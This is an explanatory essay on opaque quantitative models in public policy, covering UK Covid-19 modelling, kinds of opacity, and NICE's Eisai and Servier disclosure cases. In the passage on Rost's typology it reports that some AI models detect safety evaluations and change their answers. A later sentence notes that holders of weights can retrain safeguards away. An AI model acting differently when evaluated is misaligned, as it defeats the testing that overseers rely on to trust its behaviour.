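# Opaque quantitative models in public decisions, from election forecasts to pandemic projections

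## What a policy model is and how it reaches a decision

A policy model is a set of rules or equations that turns data and assumptions into numbers, which a public body consults or follows when it makes a decision. Governments use such models to set limits on air pollution, put a price on carbon emissions, plan hospital beds in an epidemic, issue storm warnings and estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The people affected often cannot find out how the numbers are produced. This opacity has several causes, including equations that are secret and equations that are public but too complicated to follow. How much it matters depends on what kind of number the model produces and how that number is used.

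### A model in three lines

Large policy models run to hundreds or thousands of equations, but one is enough to show the parts. Barker (1986), in *Taking a Byte Out of Abusive Agency Discretion*, a law-review note on computer models in US government agencies, uses a single line that links car exhaust to air pollution. With a figure for emissions put in, it comes to this:

- Input: cars emit 100 units of exhaust.
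- Assumption: the air would hold 5 units of pollution with no cars at all, and each unit of exhaust adds 0.1.
- Output: 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15 units of pollution.

Nearly everything open to dispute is in the middle line. Nobody has observed the 5, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cannot remove all exhaust from the country to take a reading. The 0.1 comes from measurements, and if the agency took them only in the most polluted districts, or only from old cars, the number will be wrong for the country as a whole. The model also leaves out the wind, which can disperse the fumes on a day of heavy traffic and make it look as though cars clean the air. Changing the 0.1 to 0.2 raises the output from 15 to 25, even if nobody has learned anything new about the air. Modellers make such changes on purpose to see how much a result depends on one assumption, and call this sensitivity analysis.

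*Misunderstanding Models in Environmental and Public Health Regulation* (Wagner, Fisher and Pascual, 2010) defines a model as a formal hypothesis about how the elements of a system relate mathematically. It distinguishes mechanistic models from statistical ones. A mechanistic model simulates a process step by step, such as chromium leaching through soil into groundwater. A statistical model fits a formula to measurements of chromium in both places without tracing the path between them. Most real models mix the two. The difference matters in long-range forecasts, because physical constants don't change but statistical relationships may. Barker gives the example of a petrol-consumption model based on data from before 1972, which would have missed the change in American habits after the 1973 oil shock.

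### Forecasts, projections, valuations and risk scores

With a few additions, the exhaust equation could support four different kinds of statement. "Pollution will probably reach 15 tomorrow" is a forecast. "If traffic halved, pollution would fall to 10" is a projection. "Each extra unit of exhaust causes so many dollars of harm" is a valuation. "This child, who has asthma and lives by the ring road, scores 8 out of 10 for risk of hospital admission this winter" is a risk score.

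We can check the forecast against tomorrow's reading. The projection assumes that traffic halves, so if it doesn't, we can learn little from the reading about how good the projection was. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* describes this as the difference between unconditional and conditional predictions, and adds that modellers who attach probabilities to a projection usually don't specify how probable the conditions are. Some epidemiologists use "projection" only for the case where present conditions continue and "scenario" for cases where they change, but both are conditional.

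An example from the pandemic shows how much work the "if" does. In 2020 there was a debate in Britain about relaxing social distancing over Christmas. Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*, work out how many days of lockdown it would take to undo each day of relaxation. Infections grow or shrink in proportion to exp(γ(R − 1)t), where t is the number of days, R is the reproduction number (how many people each case infects on average) and γ is the rate at which people stop being infectious. Growth over t₁ relaxed days and decline over t₂ days of lockdown cancel out when

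(R₁ − 1)t₁ + (R₂ − 1)t₂ = 0, so that t₂ = t₁ (R₁ − 1)/(1 − R₂).

If R is 2 during the relaxation and 0.8 under lockdown, each day of relaxation takes 1/0.2, or five, days of lockdown to offset. If lockdown only held R to 0.9, it would take ten. Neither figure is a forecast of what will happen at Christmas.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that ministers "failed to grasp the distinction" between forecasts and scenario modelling, according to the GB News article *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, told the Inquiry that the scenarios "were not meant to be predictions". Critics then made the same point about the Inquiry's own figure of 23,000 lives, which came from a scenario exercise about locking down a week earlier. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning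 system* describes the practice of a group of modellers that decided from the start to publish only short-term forecasts, partly because it found the difference so hard to explain to non-specialists. That avoids the confusion, but a minister cannot use a forecast for next week to learn what closing the schools would do.

A valuation goes wrong in another way. The best-known one in public policy is the social cost of carbon, the value in today's money of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Evidence can correct the physical part of the calculation, but the rest is a price put on the damage. Wagner and colleagues illustrate the split with mercury. A physical model follows the metal from a power-station chimney through the air and the wider ecosystem, and an economic model estimates what the nation would pay to avoid the harm to children's minds. Economists have to infer that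 second figure from people's behaviour, which may not follow stable probabilities. Two analysts who agree on the physical model can still disagree about the value of avoiding the harm, and no later event will show which of them was right.

A risk score ranks a person or case by the chance of some outcome. Suppose that of every ten children who score 8, seven end up in hospital. The score may be excellent as a ranking and still be wrong about three of the ten, and nothing in the number shows which three. An error that would average out in a national forecast affects a particular family here.

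Most controversies over opacity involve four kinds of model. Epidemic models use hospital records, census data and surveys of who meets whom to simulate how an infection passes from person to person. They produce forecasts for the next few weeks and projections of what a given measure would do. Climate-economic models, usually called integrated assessment models, combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, and their most contested output is the social cost of carbon. Election models turn polls, often along with economic data and past results, into a probability that each candidate will win. No law depends on them, but the public follows them closely, and they can be checked against the election result, a test that most policy models never face. Individual risk models are statistical formulas that a developer fits to the records of past defendants, patients or benefit claimants.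 The formula gives each new person a score, which a judge or caseworker sees.

### From the modeller to the minister

Britain's response to Covid-19 is an unusually well-documented example of how model results reach decision-makers. Hallett (2025), in *Core decision-making and political governance*, the report of the public inquiry that she chairs, describes the process. Questions came at first mainly from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which served the government's emergency committee, and from May 2020 from a Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office. They went to SPI-M-O, a group that grew to about 50 infectious-disease modellers from universities and the public health agency. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues explain that a small secretariat of government scientists worked with the group's chairs to turn each policy question into one that a model could answer. At least two research teams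 then analysed it independently. Except for the reproduction number and the medium-term projections, the chairs and secretariat did not combine the teams' results arithmetically, but weighed them and wrote a consensus statement. The statement went to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), where Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired a group of experts from medicine, virology, behavioural science and other fields. SAGE then advised ministers, who made the decisions.

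Problems arose at several of these handovers. Vallance told the Inquiry that the government often asked questions "too granular for the evidence that was available", and that requests to model very specific options overwhelmed SPI-M-O. According to openDemocracy, Graham Medley, who co-chaired the group, testified that the government had not told the modellers what it would count as a successful, or "less worse", outcome. For some weeks in the spring of 2020, Vallance found it unclear how scientific advice was reaching the new ministerial committees. The independent teams were also less evenly matched than the design implies. Leon Danon, a co-author of the 2021 account, told the Inquiry that modellers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated SPI-M-O, and that this made the advice less robust. The UK Government, in its response to the Inquiry,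 acknowledges a failure "to turn scientific advice into coherent policy". Some of this was due to the speed of events. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* observes that in a crisis people gather evidence, decide and intervene at the same time.

On 16 March 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson, citing SAGE, said that without drastic action cases "could double every 5 or 6 days". Lorenzo Pellis and colleagues, in a paper introduced by Brooks-Pollock and colleagues, found a doubling time of three days in the UK and several other European countries that month. Over twelve days, cases would increase fourfold if they doubled every six days, but sixteenfold if they doubled every three.

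### Three routes to a decision

In the British case, the model was one input among several. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* notes that SPI-M-O's work contained no economics and no study of behaviour. Ministers therefore had to look elsewhere for the cost of a lockdown.

In other cases, a rule or law makes the model's output decisive. Under the US Clean Air Act, states must use models to show that their air will meet national standards by a deadline, or they may lose federal highway money. Under the Clean Water Act programme for polluted rivers, as Wagner and colleagues describe it, modellers are asked to calculate precisely how much pollution must be cut for a river to meet the standard, and officials then share out the cuts. Court rulings can also make decisions depend on models. In the "benzene" case of 1980, a plurality of the US Supreme Court required the workplace-safety regulator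 to establish a "significant risk" before acting, which in practice meant producing a number from a model.

Sometimes a model's output takes effect without anyone reviewing it. A benefits office might use software that compares each claimant's declared earnings with tax records, calculates any overpayment and sends a demand for repayment.

The route from a model's output to a decision affects who can catch a mistake. A minister with several sources may notice that one figure is out of line. Where the law ties the decision to the output, an objector has to challenge the model itself, and needs to know how it works to do so. Where the decision is automated, the first person to look at the result may be the claimant who opens the benefits office's letter. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a case about agency rule-making that Barker discusses at length, a US federal appeals court accepted an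 EPA model of the electricity industry but insisted that responsibility for the policy stay with the agency "rather than the computer". Even a model that is officially one input among several can settle the matter if it supplies the only figure available.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a model does what its design says: in the exhaust example, that the program multiplies by 0.1 and not by 0.01. Validation checks that the design suits the purpose, and no amount of proofreading code will do that. (Weather forecasters use "verification" for something else, the scoring of forecasts against outcomes.)

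A 1970 gas-price case shows why both are necessary. The US Federal Power Commission had a model that predicted how many wells energy companies would drill from the price of gas, but it left out the cost of drilling. For a two-cent price ceiling, the model predicted more exploratory wells in a single year than companies had drilled since 1940. An appeals court rejected the model, though its arithmetic may have been correct.

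Barker suggests that outsiders test a model by running it on data from ten years ago to see whether it correctly predicts the present. They can also "insult" it, for instance by setting interest rates at 150 per cent; if the model cannot handle this, its builders may have restricted the possible results. They can ask how many runs it took to reach the published version, because a large number suggests that somebody was looking for a result they already wanted. Barker says a model that passes may still be wrong, so the tests are more useful for finding bad models than for confirming good ones.

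Naomi Oreskes and colleagues object to saying that a model of a natural system has been "verified" or "validated", and Wagner and colleagues endorse their argument. They hold that neither is possible, and that a modeller can only show how closely the model matches the world and where the match ends. This is right if the words mean proof. But regulators and modellers mostly need a weaker judgement, that a model is good enough for a stated use, and that judgement comes in degrees.

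Even the weaker check often gets little time. SPI-M-O relied on quick review by fellow members and on comparison between teams, and put less emphasis on reproducibility. *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy* describes validation as an often overlooked part of modelling and cites a case in which researchers compared ten earlier projections of HIV in South Africa with a 2012 household survey and found that the projections were consistently too low.

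### An old dispute

Lawyers were complaining about opaque models before most offices had a computer. By the early 1980s, US agencies and the companies that argued before them were using econometric models, which estimate economic relationships statistically from past data. The Wharton model of the US economy had 1,600 equations, and its commercial rival from Data Resources had 800. Otto Eckstein, the chairman of Data Resources, said in 1983 that his firm's forecasts were "60% model and 40% judgment". By that estimate, a critic who obtained all 800 equations would still have lacked the 40% that came from judgment.

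Agencies used regression models to set Medicare premiums, predict injuries in plane crashes and decide how growers could market oranges. Barker found only three federal bodies with formal guidelines for reviewing computer models and drafted a rule for all agencies. Anyone relying on a model would have had to state its assumptions, show how the results changed when the assumptions did, and give other parties access to the data and programs. They would also have had to provide, on request, any alternative studies they had completed and a description of those they had considered but never finished, with the reasons why. The rule exempted information that freedom-of-information law protects. In Barker's view, a documented model lays out reasoning that would otherwise stay in an official's head, and it can correct intuition. For example, the EPA's electricity model indicated that tighter limits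 on new coal plants might not lower national sulphur dioxide emissions, because clean plants that cost more to run would run less.

Wagner and colleagues argued in 2010 that officials and judges mistakenly treat models as "answer machines" that deliver facts, when models are better at mapping relationships and showing where the uncertainties lie. They traced two opposite errors to this expectation. Most courts they surveyed deferred to an agency's model almost completely. A few rejected a model once its uncertainties came to light, as an appeals court did in 1983 when it struck down a ban on formaldehyde insulation because the cancer estimate rested on one large rat study. The expectation also discourages agencies from updating outdated models, because revising the model behind a rule risks a new round of public comment and litigation.

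It is less clear whether this is a misunderstanding. Much of the evidence comes from statutes and court opinions, which record what officials had to put in writing but reveal little about what they believed. Roy Albert, an EPA scientist whom Wagner and colleagues cite as a dissenter, held that a scientist's job is to take a position on a risk, since rejecting one figure only means settling on another. A legal limit on benzene, for example, has to be a number. An official who treats a model as an answer machine may know that it isn't one but be obeying a law whose drafters assumed it was.

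## Four kinds of opacity

People who call a model opaque may mean that its owner keeps it secret, that they cannot read it, that nobody can follow it, or that they cannot find where somebody's judgement drives the result. Resolving one of these complaints often does not help with the others.

Secrecy means that the owner withholds the model's equations, code or underlying data. The owner could end it at any time by handing them over. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts consult at sentencing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes it as a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess if it were not protected as a trade secret.

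Illegibility means that outsiders have the model but few of them can read it. Sometimes the reader lacks the skill. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, compares such a reader to a motorist who opens the bonnet and doesn't understand the engine. Sometimes the model is badly written, as critics said of CovidSim, the Imperial College pandemic model, when its code came out in 2020. Either way, the people who built the model can still explain it.

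A model is opaque through complexity when even its makers cannot follow how it produces a given output, though they may have written every line of its code. HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, performs too many calculations for anyone to retrace. AI weather models, which learn from past weather, are even harder to follow.

Buried judgement means that the owner has published everything and a competent reader can follow it, but the choices that most affect the result are hard to find or do not look like choices. Integrated assessment models of the climate and the economy are the usual example. *Deepening transparency about value-laden assumptions in energy and environmental modelling* (Bistline, Budolfson and Francis, 2020) discusses a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on limiting warming to 1.5 °C. The report's scenarios were in a public database,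 but the modellers had not tested other discount rates, the rates at which a model marks down future costs and benefits. Different rates could have changed how fast emissions had to fall. Some judgements are even harder to spot because they do not appear in any list of parameter values. For example, most of these models work with average outcomes, which amounts to assuming that society is indifferent to risk.

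The four kinds can be distinguished by giving an outsider every file and then an afternoon with a patient expert. The files end secrecy. If the outsider still doesn't understand the model but the expert can explain it, the problem is illegibility. If the expert doesn't understand it either, the problem is complexity. Buried judgement is harder to detect this way. The expert may explain every line correctly but never mention that one of them settles a moral question, because everyone in the field settles it the same way.

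Each kind of opacity also needs its own remedy. Posting an undocumented program online ends only the secrecy. A developer who replaces a neural network with a short formula has dealt with the complexity but can still keep the formula secret. Modellers can publish a sensitivity analysis that covers the contested values, as Bistline and colleagues recommend, while keeping the code private. In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) list eight sources of opacity and likewise argue that the best way to make a system transparent depends on which source makes it opaque.

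### Humphreys, Burrell and Creel

Most philosophical work on opacity starts from a definition by the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. In a mathematical proof, these would be the steps that X regards as part of the justification. The process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of these elements. Humphreys was writing about computer simulation. He argues that before the 1940s scientists could not automate the path from theory to application so completely that parts of it became inaccessible to people.

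Humphreys's definition makes opacity relative to a person and a date, which is right for public decisions. A secret formula is opaque to the defendant but not to its author, and may stop being opaque to the defendant next week. Essential opacity corresponds roughly to complexity. But the definition does not distinguish secrecy from illegibility, because it covers only whether a person lacks knowledge, not why. It also misses buried judgement, because an analyst may know every step of a calculation, including the step that discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, without knowing that economists and philosophers dispute the figure.

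In *Opacity thought through* (2021), Beisbart finds a problem with the word "elements". If an element is a large chunk of the computation, such as the state of the simulated climate at one date, a scientist can know its result by looking at the output, so the simulation isn't opaque. If an element is a single addition, it is doubtful that knowing each one matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had proposed instead that a simulation is opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart agrees that most simulations fail that test but considers it too narrow. He calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why it gives the results it does. That is closer to what an official needs. Someone who learns that a simulation gives a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres, to use Beisbart's figure, is helped more by knowing why the answer is 0.44 and not 0.2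 than by checking the additions.

Accounts in the tradition of Humphreys trace opacity to some limitation of the observer. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in simulation and machine learning has no such origin. The practical consequence is similar on either view, since no training course would remove the opacity.

The closest precursor to the four-way division is the sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on machine learning. It distinguishes deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between human-scale reasoning and the mathematics of machine learning, which adjusts a great many quantities at once. These roughly match secrecy, illegibility and complexity. However, illegibility includes both readers' lack of technical skill and code written so badly that trained programmers can't follow it, a problem that can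 be fixed by rewriting the code. Complexity is also broader than Burrell's mismatch, because it can arise in programs that people wrote by hand.

Buried judgement has no counterpart in Burrell's list, which is unsurprising in a paper about classifiers such as spam filters. Rost, who extends the list to six types, comes closer with "regulatory opacity". The EU's AI Act requires "fairness" and "human oversight", and standards bodies turn those words into technical specifications, so engineers settle a political question in a document few citizens will read. Rost also includes a type outside all four kinds. Some recent AI models can distinguish a safety evaluation from ordinary use with nearly 80 per cent accuracy and adjust their answers, whereas a formula for exhaust fumes gives the same answer in both. An examiner with every file could therefore still be wrong about how such an AI model will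 behave in use.

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, takes up only the opacity that troubles skilled people with full access, and so deliberately leaves out secrecy and lack of expertise. What remains, mostly complexity, she divides by what the skilled person wants to know:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, that is, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
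- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

A model that is transparent in one way may still be opaque in another. Climate models accumulate kludges, local fixes that make the parts work together but have no basis in theory, so the code that runs may no longer quite match the algorithm in the documentation. A person with the weights of a small neural network can trace every artificial neuron's response to an image and still be unable to state the rule the network has learned. During a run, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, and reading the program would not reveal the error.

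Creel's best evidence that access is not enough comes from cosmology. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, computed the same quantity with two widely used software packages, CLASS and CAMB. Comparing the results exposed previously unknown coding errors, even though anyone could have inspected the code beforehand. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the habit of assuming that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. The cosmologists' experience supports at least the first part of that criticism.

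One of Creel's examples is a model of American presidential elections that the economist Ray Fair published in 1978, in which a strong economy favors the party in power. Creel counts the model as opaque until somebody explains why the correlation holds. It is not opaque by the definition used here, because a voter can see exactly how the prediction follows from the economic figures. The model lacks a theory of voters, which Fair could not have supplied by disclosing more.

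### A sealed formula and a published network

Imagine two cities that score benefit claimants to decide whom to investigate for fraud. Northtown uses a formula with three variables (changes of address, missed appointments and months since the last job) and keeps it secret. Southtown uses a neural network with a billion weights and has put the network, its code and its training data online.

Northtown's model is the transparent one by the usual technical standard. In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine criticize explainable AI researchers for tending to rank systems by comparing them with simple ones, such as linear regression, that they assume are transparent. Northtown's formula may well be a linear regression, but claimants there know nothing about it. Facchini and Termine conclude that the meaning of opacity depends on the context and on who is using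 the system, and the two cities support this conclusion.

The claimant in Southtown can download the network, but it is too large to work through by hand. If each weight needed one multiplication, working out a single score at one multiplication a second, day and night, would take almost 32 years. The claimant can still run the network on a computer, perhaps with help from an advice charity, first with the true details and then without the change of address, to see whether the score falls. A researcher can do the same with a million invented claimants and look for patterns by district or nationality. Nobody outside Northtown's offices can run such tests on its sealed formula, so it is more opaque than the network to someone investigating unfair treatment.

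Inside the offices the order is reversed, and Southtown's model is the more opaque one. Northtown's analyst can tell a caseworker in a sentence why a claimant scored 14, but Southtown's engineers cannot do this for the network they built.

The two cases also differ in how hard the opacity would be to cure, and by that measure Southtown's is much worse. Northtown could simply publish its formula. Even if it didn't, outsiders could recover the formula with four test cases, provided it is a weighted sum and the city lets people submit them. A case with all three variables at zero gives the constant, and three more, each raising a single variable by one, give the weights. Southtown has already disclosed everything, and the opacity that remains is hard to remove. It could switch to a simpler model, which might be less accurate, or add a tool such as LIME, which Creel discusses. LIME tests the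 network on variations of one case, fits a simple linear model to the responses, and reports the three or four factors that counted most there. This can expose odd patterns, but Creel calls the result an "ersatz explanation", and the network doesn't compute its output from that short list.

Size matters more here than the type of model. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classes every system based on neural networks as opaque both in practice and in principle, which is too sweeping. The perceptron of 1958, an ancestor of today's networks, adds up its weighted inputs and returns one if the total passes a threshold and zero otherwise. With three inputs, it would be no harder to follow than Northtown's formula.

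Even if Northtown publishes its model and Southtown replaces its network with a short one, claimants could still not know what matters most. If the cities fitted their models to past investigations, the scores reflect where investigators chose to look, and people in heavily policed districts will score high whether or not they cheat more. Creel makes this point about reoffending scores that rely on arrests. Where arrest rates for the same crime differ by race, the data are biased, and inspecting the algorithm or the code won't reveal it. Rost's view that forced disclosure would restore oversight of a tool like COMPAS therefore holds only if the disclosure includes where the data came from. Somebody also chose the score at which an investigation starts, and so decided how many honest people the city may trouble to catch one cheat. The published model shows that decision only as a number, with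 no explanation.

### One term for secret and complex models

*The AQuA Book* (2025), the British government's guidance on sound analysis from the Government Analysis Function, defines black box models as those whose workings are "not visible, easily understood, or succinctly explained", and expressly includes proprietary models. The term covers both Northtown's formula and Southtown's network.

It makes sense to join them because an official who has to rely on the output can see only the inputs and outputs either way, and so has to depend more on expert review and tests of the results. A single category also prevents a supplier from avoiding those checks by saying that its secret formula is simple.

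Calling both secret formulas and complex models "black boxes" makes it harder to see which remedy applies. The book's advice on black boxes is mostly about machine learning: keep back some data for testing, set thresholds for retraining, and consult an ethics committee. It doesn't include asking the owner for the equations, which would be the obvious step for Northtown's formula. The term also makes a commercial arrangement sound like a technical fact, though a department can negotiate over a contract but can't negotiate away the complexity of a model with a billion weights. If the contract is already signed and the supplier refuses to share the equations, the advice on testing is still the best available.

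The definition does not cover buried judgement, because a clear, public spreadsheet is not a black box even if its assumptions are contentious. The book deals with buried judgement separately, through a log that records each assumption, its effect and reliability, the reason for it, and who made it and signed it off.

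## What must be disclosed, and to whom

A department that asks a supplier to disclose its model may get a two-page summary, a locked spreadsheet or a program that anybody can run. The supplier can call any of these disclosure, but they allow very different checks. Who receives them also matters. A file that a drug company's economists could analyse in a week may be useless to a patient, and a model's owner who would never post the file online may still show it to a reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement.

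### From a description to a working copy

Take the one-line exhaust model again, in which pollution equals 5 plus 0.1 for each unit of exhaust. Its owner could release it in stages:

| What the owner releases | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Plain description | Whether the model suits the question. A reader learns, for example, that it ignores the wind. |
| Equations | Whether the reasoning holds together, and what the output should be for a given input. |
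| Data | Whether the measurements support the 0.1, or came only from old cars. |
| Code | Whether the program follows the equations, or multiplies by 0.01 by mistake. |
| Executable model | How far the output moves when the outsider changes an input or an assumption. |
| For AI, test access | How the model answers questions of the tester's choosing, while it stays on the owner's computers. |
| For AI, the weights | The same, without limits or supervision, and also what happens inside the network. |

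The order is only a rough guide, because owners can skip steps. Test access lets people run a model without knowing anything else about it. A read-only spreadsheet shows every formula but doesn't let the reader change a number. Owners may release data last, especially medical records, so outsiders may have the code and still be unable to check the 0.1. The scientists who called on pandemic modellers in 2020 to share their code were asking for less than a working copy, because code may not run without its input files.

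Test access and weights differ mainly in who has control. An owner who offers test access can cap the number of questions, see what the tester asks and update the model the next day, so the tester can't be sure they examined the version that a benefits office uses. Someone who holds the weights has a fixed copy and can test it in private. But the owner can't take the weights back, and anyone who has them can train the model further, including to remove its safeguards. Neither kind of access reveals what data the developer trained the model on.

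### Four audiences

Public release gives access to people no agency would think to invite as reviewers, such as a student who finds an error ten years later. It also gives access to business rivals and anyone who wants to game the model.

The parties affected by a decision have the strongest motive to check a model closely, and companies among them often have the skill. They can also agree to conditions, such as using the model file only to comment on the decision. But they look for errors that hurt them, so a manufacturer has little reason to report a mistake that makes its own drug look better.

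A regulator can often demand the files as a condition of an approval or a contract, and can keep them secret. That protects the owner, but the public depends on the regulator having the time and staff to examine them.

A vetted reviewer is an outside expert who sees the material under a confidentiality agreement. This arrangement can give one person access to everything, including patient records, but everyone else gets only the reviewer's verdict. The value of that verdict depends on who chose the reviewer and whether the reviewer may publish an unwelcome finding.

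The best-known English case on disclosing a model concerns an affected party that had already seen almost all of it.

### Eisai's read-only spreadsheet

The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), as it was then called, advised the National Health Service in England and Wales on which treatments were worth their cost. For each appraisal, it invited companies, patient groups and professional bodies to be "consultees", who could comment on drafts and appeal against the result. In 2004 it began appraising a group of Alzheimer's drugs, including donepezil, which Eisai sold as Aricept. These facts come from the High Court's judgment in *Eisai Ltd. v The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2007).

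An academic group in Southampton built an Excel model of the drugs' cost-effectiveness. Its main output was the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as less. NICE generally accepted treatments that cost up to about £20,000 per QALY and seldom recommended any above £30,000.

A rough calculation shows how sensitive such a figure can be to the estimated benefit. The treatment was said to cost £2.50 a day, or about £912 a year. If that were the only cost and a year of treatment added 0.01 of a QALY, which is less than four days of full health, the cost per QALY would be about £91,000. If the gain were 0.03, or eleven days, it would be about £30,000, so an extra week of estimated benefit would move the treatment from clearly too expensive to borderline.

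NICE's own estimates changed almost as much. Its first estimate for donepezil was about £94,000 per QALY. The appraisal committee asked for assumptions more favourable to the drugs, which lowered the estimate to about £54,000. Further adjustments, and limiting treatment to patients with moderately severe disease, lowered it to between £31,000 and £38,000. In November 2006 NICE recommended the drugs only for disease of moderate severity.

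Eisai first asked for the spreadsheet in February 2005 and received a read-only copy the same day. A user could follow the formulae, run the model and see the result, but could not change the assumptions and run it again. Later that month Eisai asked for the fully executable version, and NICE refused.

Eisai's case for the executable version, which the Court of Appeal accepted in 2008, can be set out as six premises and a conclusion:

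1. NICE's guidance largely determines whether patients get a drug, and NICE had promised an open process, so fairness demands more of it than of an ordinary consultation.
2. People whom a public body consults must have enough information to make an intelligent response.
3. The model is central to the decision, because it produces the figure that the committee compares with the £20,000 and £30,000 thresholds.
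4. An intelligent response to a model includes testing whether it is reliable, which means changing its assumptions to see what happens.
5. Nobody can do that with a read-only copy.
6. NICE's reasons for withholding the executable version do not outweigh this disadvantage.
7. Fairness therefore requires NICE to release it.

NICE partly disputed the first premise, arguing that Eisai was not on trial and had only a commercial hope at stake. The main dispute was over the fourth. Mrs Justice Dobbs, who heard the case in the High Court, thought that Eisai had already made an intelligent response. It had 70 pages explaining the model and had sent NICE an 18-page critique by an economist, and NICE had altered the model after comments from consultees. Eisai lacked only the chance to "run or play with the system". Dobbs added that only two of the committee's 30 members had the executable version,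 so Eisai was in much the same position as the other members.

The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. According to the case digest *Eisai Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*, Lord Justice Richards found that the refusal put consultees "at a significant disadvantage in challenging the reliability of the model". This seems the better view. Dobbs's evidence proves that Eisai could criticise what it saw, but an 18-page critique can't show what its author would have found by running the spreadsheet. If ten assumptions are in dispute and each has two plausible values, there are 1,024 versions of the model, and a consultee can't ask NICE by letter to run them all. The comparison with the committee also helps Eisai as much as NICE, because if 28 of the 30 decision-makers relied on a briefing, there was more need for somebody outside to test the model.

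### NICE's replies

NICE said that checking the model was its own job, that peer reviewers and its technical staff had done so, and that a company with money at stake was the wrong body to do it again. Dobbs agreed, but the Court of Appeal held that fairness requires that consultees be able to test reliability for themselves, according to Casemine's summary of the judgment, *Eisai Ltd. v. National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*. NICE's point about self-interest has some force, but NICE would still have decided whether any error that Eisai reported was real, and it could have repeated Eisai's runs to find out.

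NICE also said that it owed confidentiality to the Southampton academics, who held the intellectual property in the model. Richards found no express duty of confidentiality in their research contract, and one would have been surprising because the Secretary of State had commissioned and paid for the model for the appraisal. The read-only copy already contained all the relevant information, so it was hard to say what confidential information the executable version would reveal. NICE had not shown that the academics would have refused permission if pressed.

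Finally, NICE said that releasing executable models would add two to three months to an appraisal and create work for its staff. Richards accepted the estimate for the sake of argument. But this appraisal had taken nearly three years from the final scope to the published guidance, and NICE could set deadlines and conditions for using the file. *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*, in the legal digest LAG, quotes his general rule that a court should be "very slow" to let administrative considerations prevent release if fairness otherwise requires it.

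The court left the existing guidance in force, but NICE had to release the model, hear Eisai's comments and decide again, with a right of appeal. The Law Lords then refused NICE permission to appeal, and Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reported that NICE now accepted it must give consultees executable models on request. Even after Eisai gained access to the model, NICE kept the restriction until 2011, when it used a different model in a new appraisal and recommended the drugs for mild disease as well.

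### When the secret belongs to somebody else

Less than a year after the Eisai ruling, NICE was in the High Court defending a model that it had not shown to any consultee, even in read-only form. The case, *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009), concerned strontium ranelate, an osteoporosis drug made by Servier. NICE preferred a cheaper drug and recommended Servier's only for a limited group of patients.

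The model, built at the University of Sheffield, depended on equations that predict a woman's risk of a fracture from her age, bone density, smoking and other factors. The equations belonged to John Kanis, a professor of bone disease, who had supplied them in return for a signed promise of confidentiality. By the time of the trial, neither he nor the lead modeller could find the signed copy. The lead modeller said that even a read-only version of the model would have let a reader work out the equations from the results in its cells. So hardly anybody saw the model, not even the members of the appraisal committee, whose decision rested on it.

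NICE conceded that the model was important and the process was not transparent, and relied only on its promise of confidentiality. Its chairman, Michael Rawlins, explained that there is little published evidence for a new drug, and that the company may keep the price confidential until shortly before launch. NICE can't compel anyone to disclose such material, so it must either accept it in confidence or do without. Rawlins said that if NICE broke its word, nobody would offer it confidential information again.

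Servier argued that the Eisai ruling obliged NICE to disclose the model regardless. Mr Justice Holman disagreed, because the claim to confidentiality in Eisai had turned out to have no legal basis, whereas Kanis had an express promise. Richards had recorded a concession by NICE's lawyer that the public interest could be a defence to breaking a confidence, but Holman did not treat this as a ruling and thought a public body could not break such a promise. Under the rule he set out, NICE must normally disclose the executable model and the data behind it. It may promise confidentiality only in exceptional cases, where the material matters enough to the appraisal and NICE has tried hard enough to get permission to disclose it. The promise must be as narrow as possible, and NICE must keep taking all reasonable steps to have it lifted.

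NICE lost because of that last duty. In February 2008 Kanis told NICE that he could in principle make his algorithms available, and offered to meet its chief executive, Andrew Dillon, to discuss terms. An official then told Dillon he could either meet Kanis or repeat the request, which she didn't expect to succeed but which would mean NICE had formally done its duty. Dillon had a colleague telephone Kanis, who said he would rather talk to Dillon. Dillon wrote a letter that never arrived, and nearly eight weeks passed before he sent it again. In May he wrote as if Kanis had agreed to full release, and when Kanis replied that he had not, the correspondence ended. Holman found that NICE had made only a token effort. It could have proposed showing the data to named people at each organisation under confidentiality agreements, and Kanis, by then a witness for Servier, said he would accept this.

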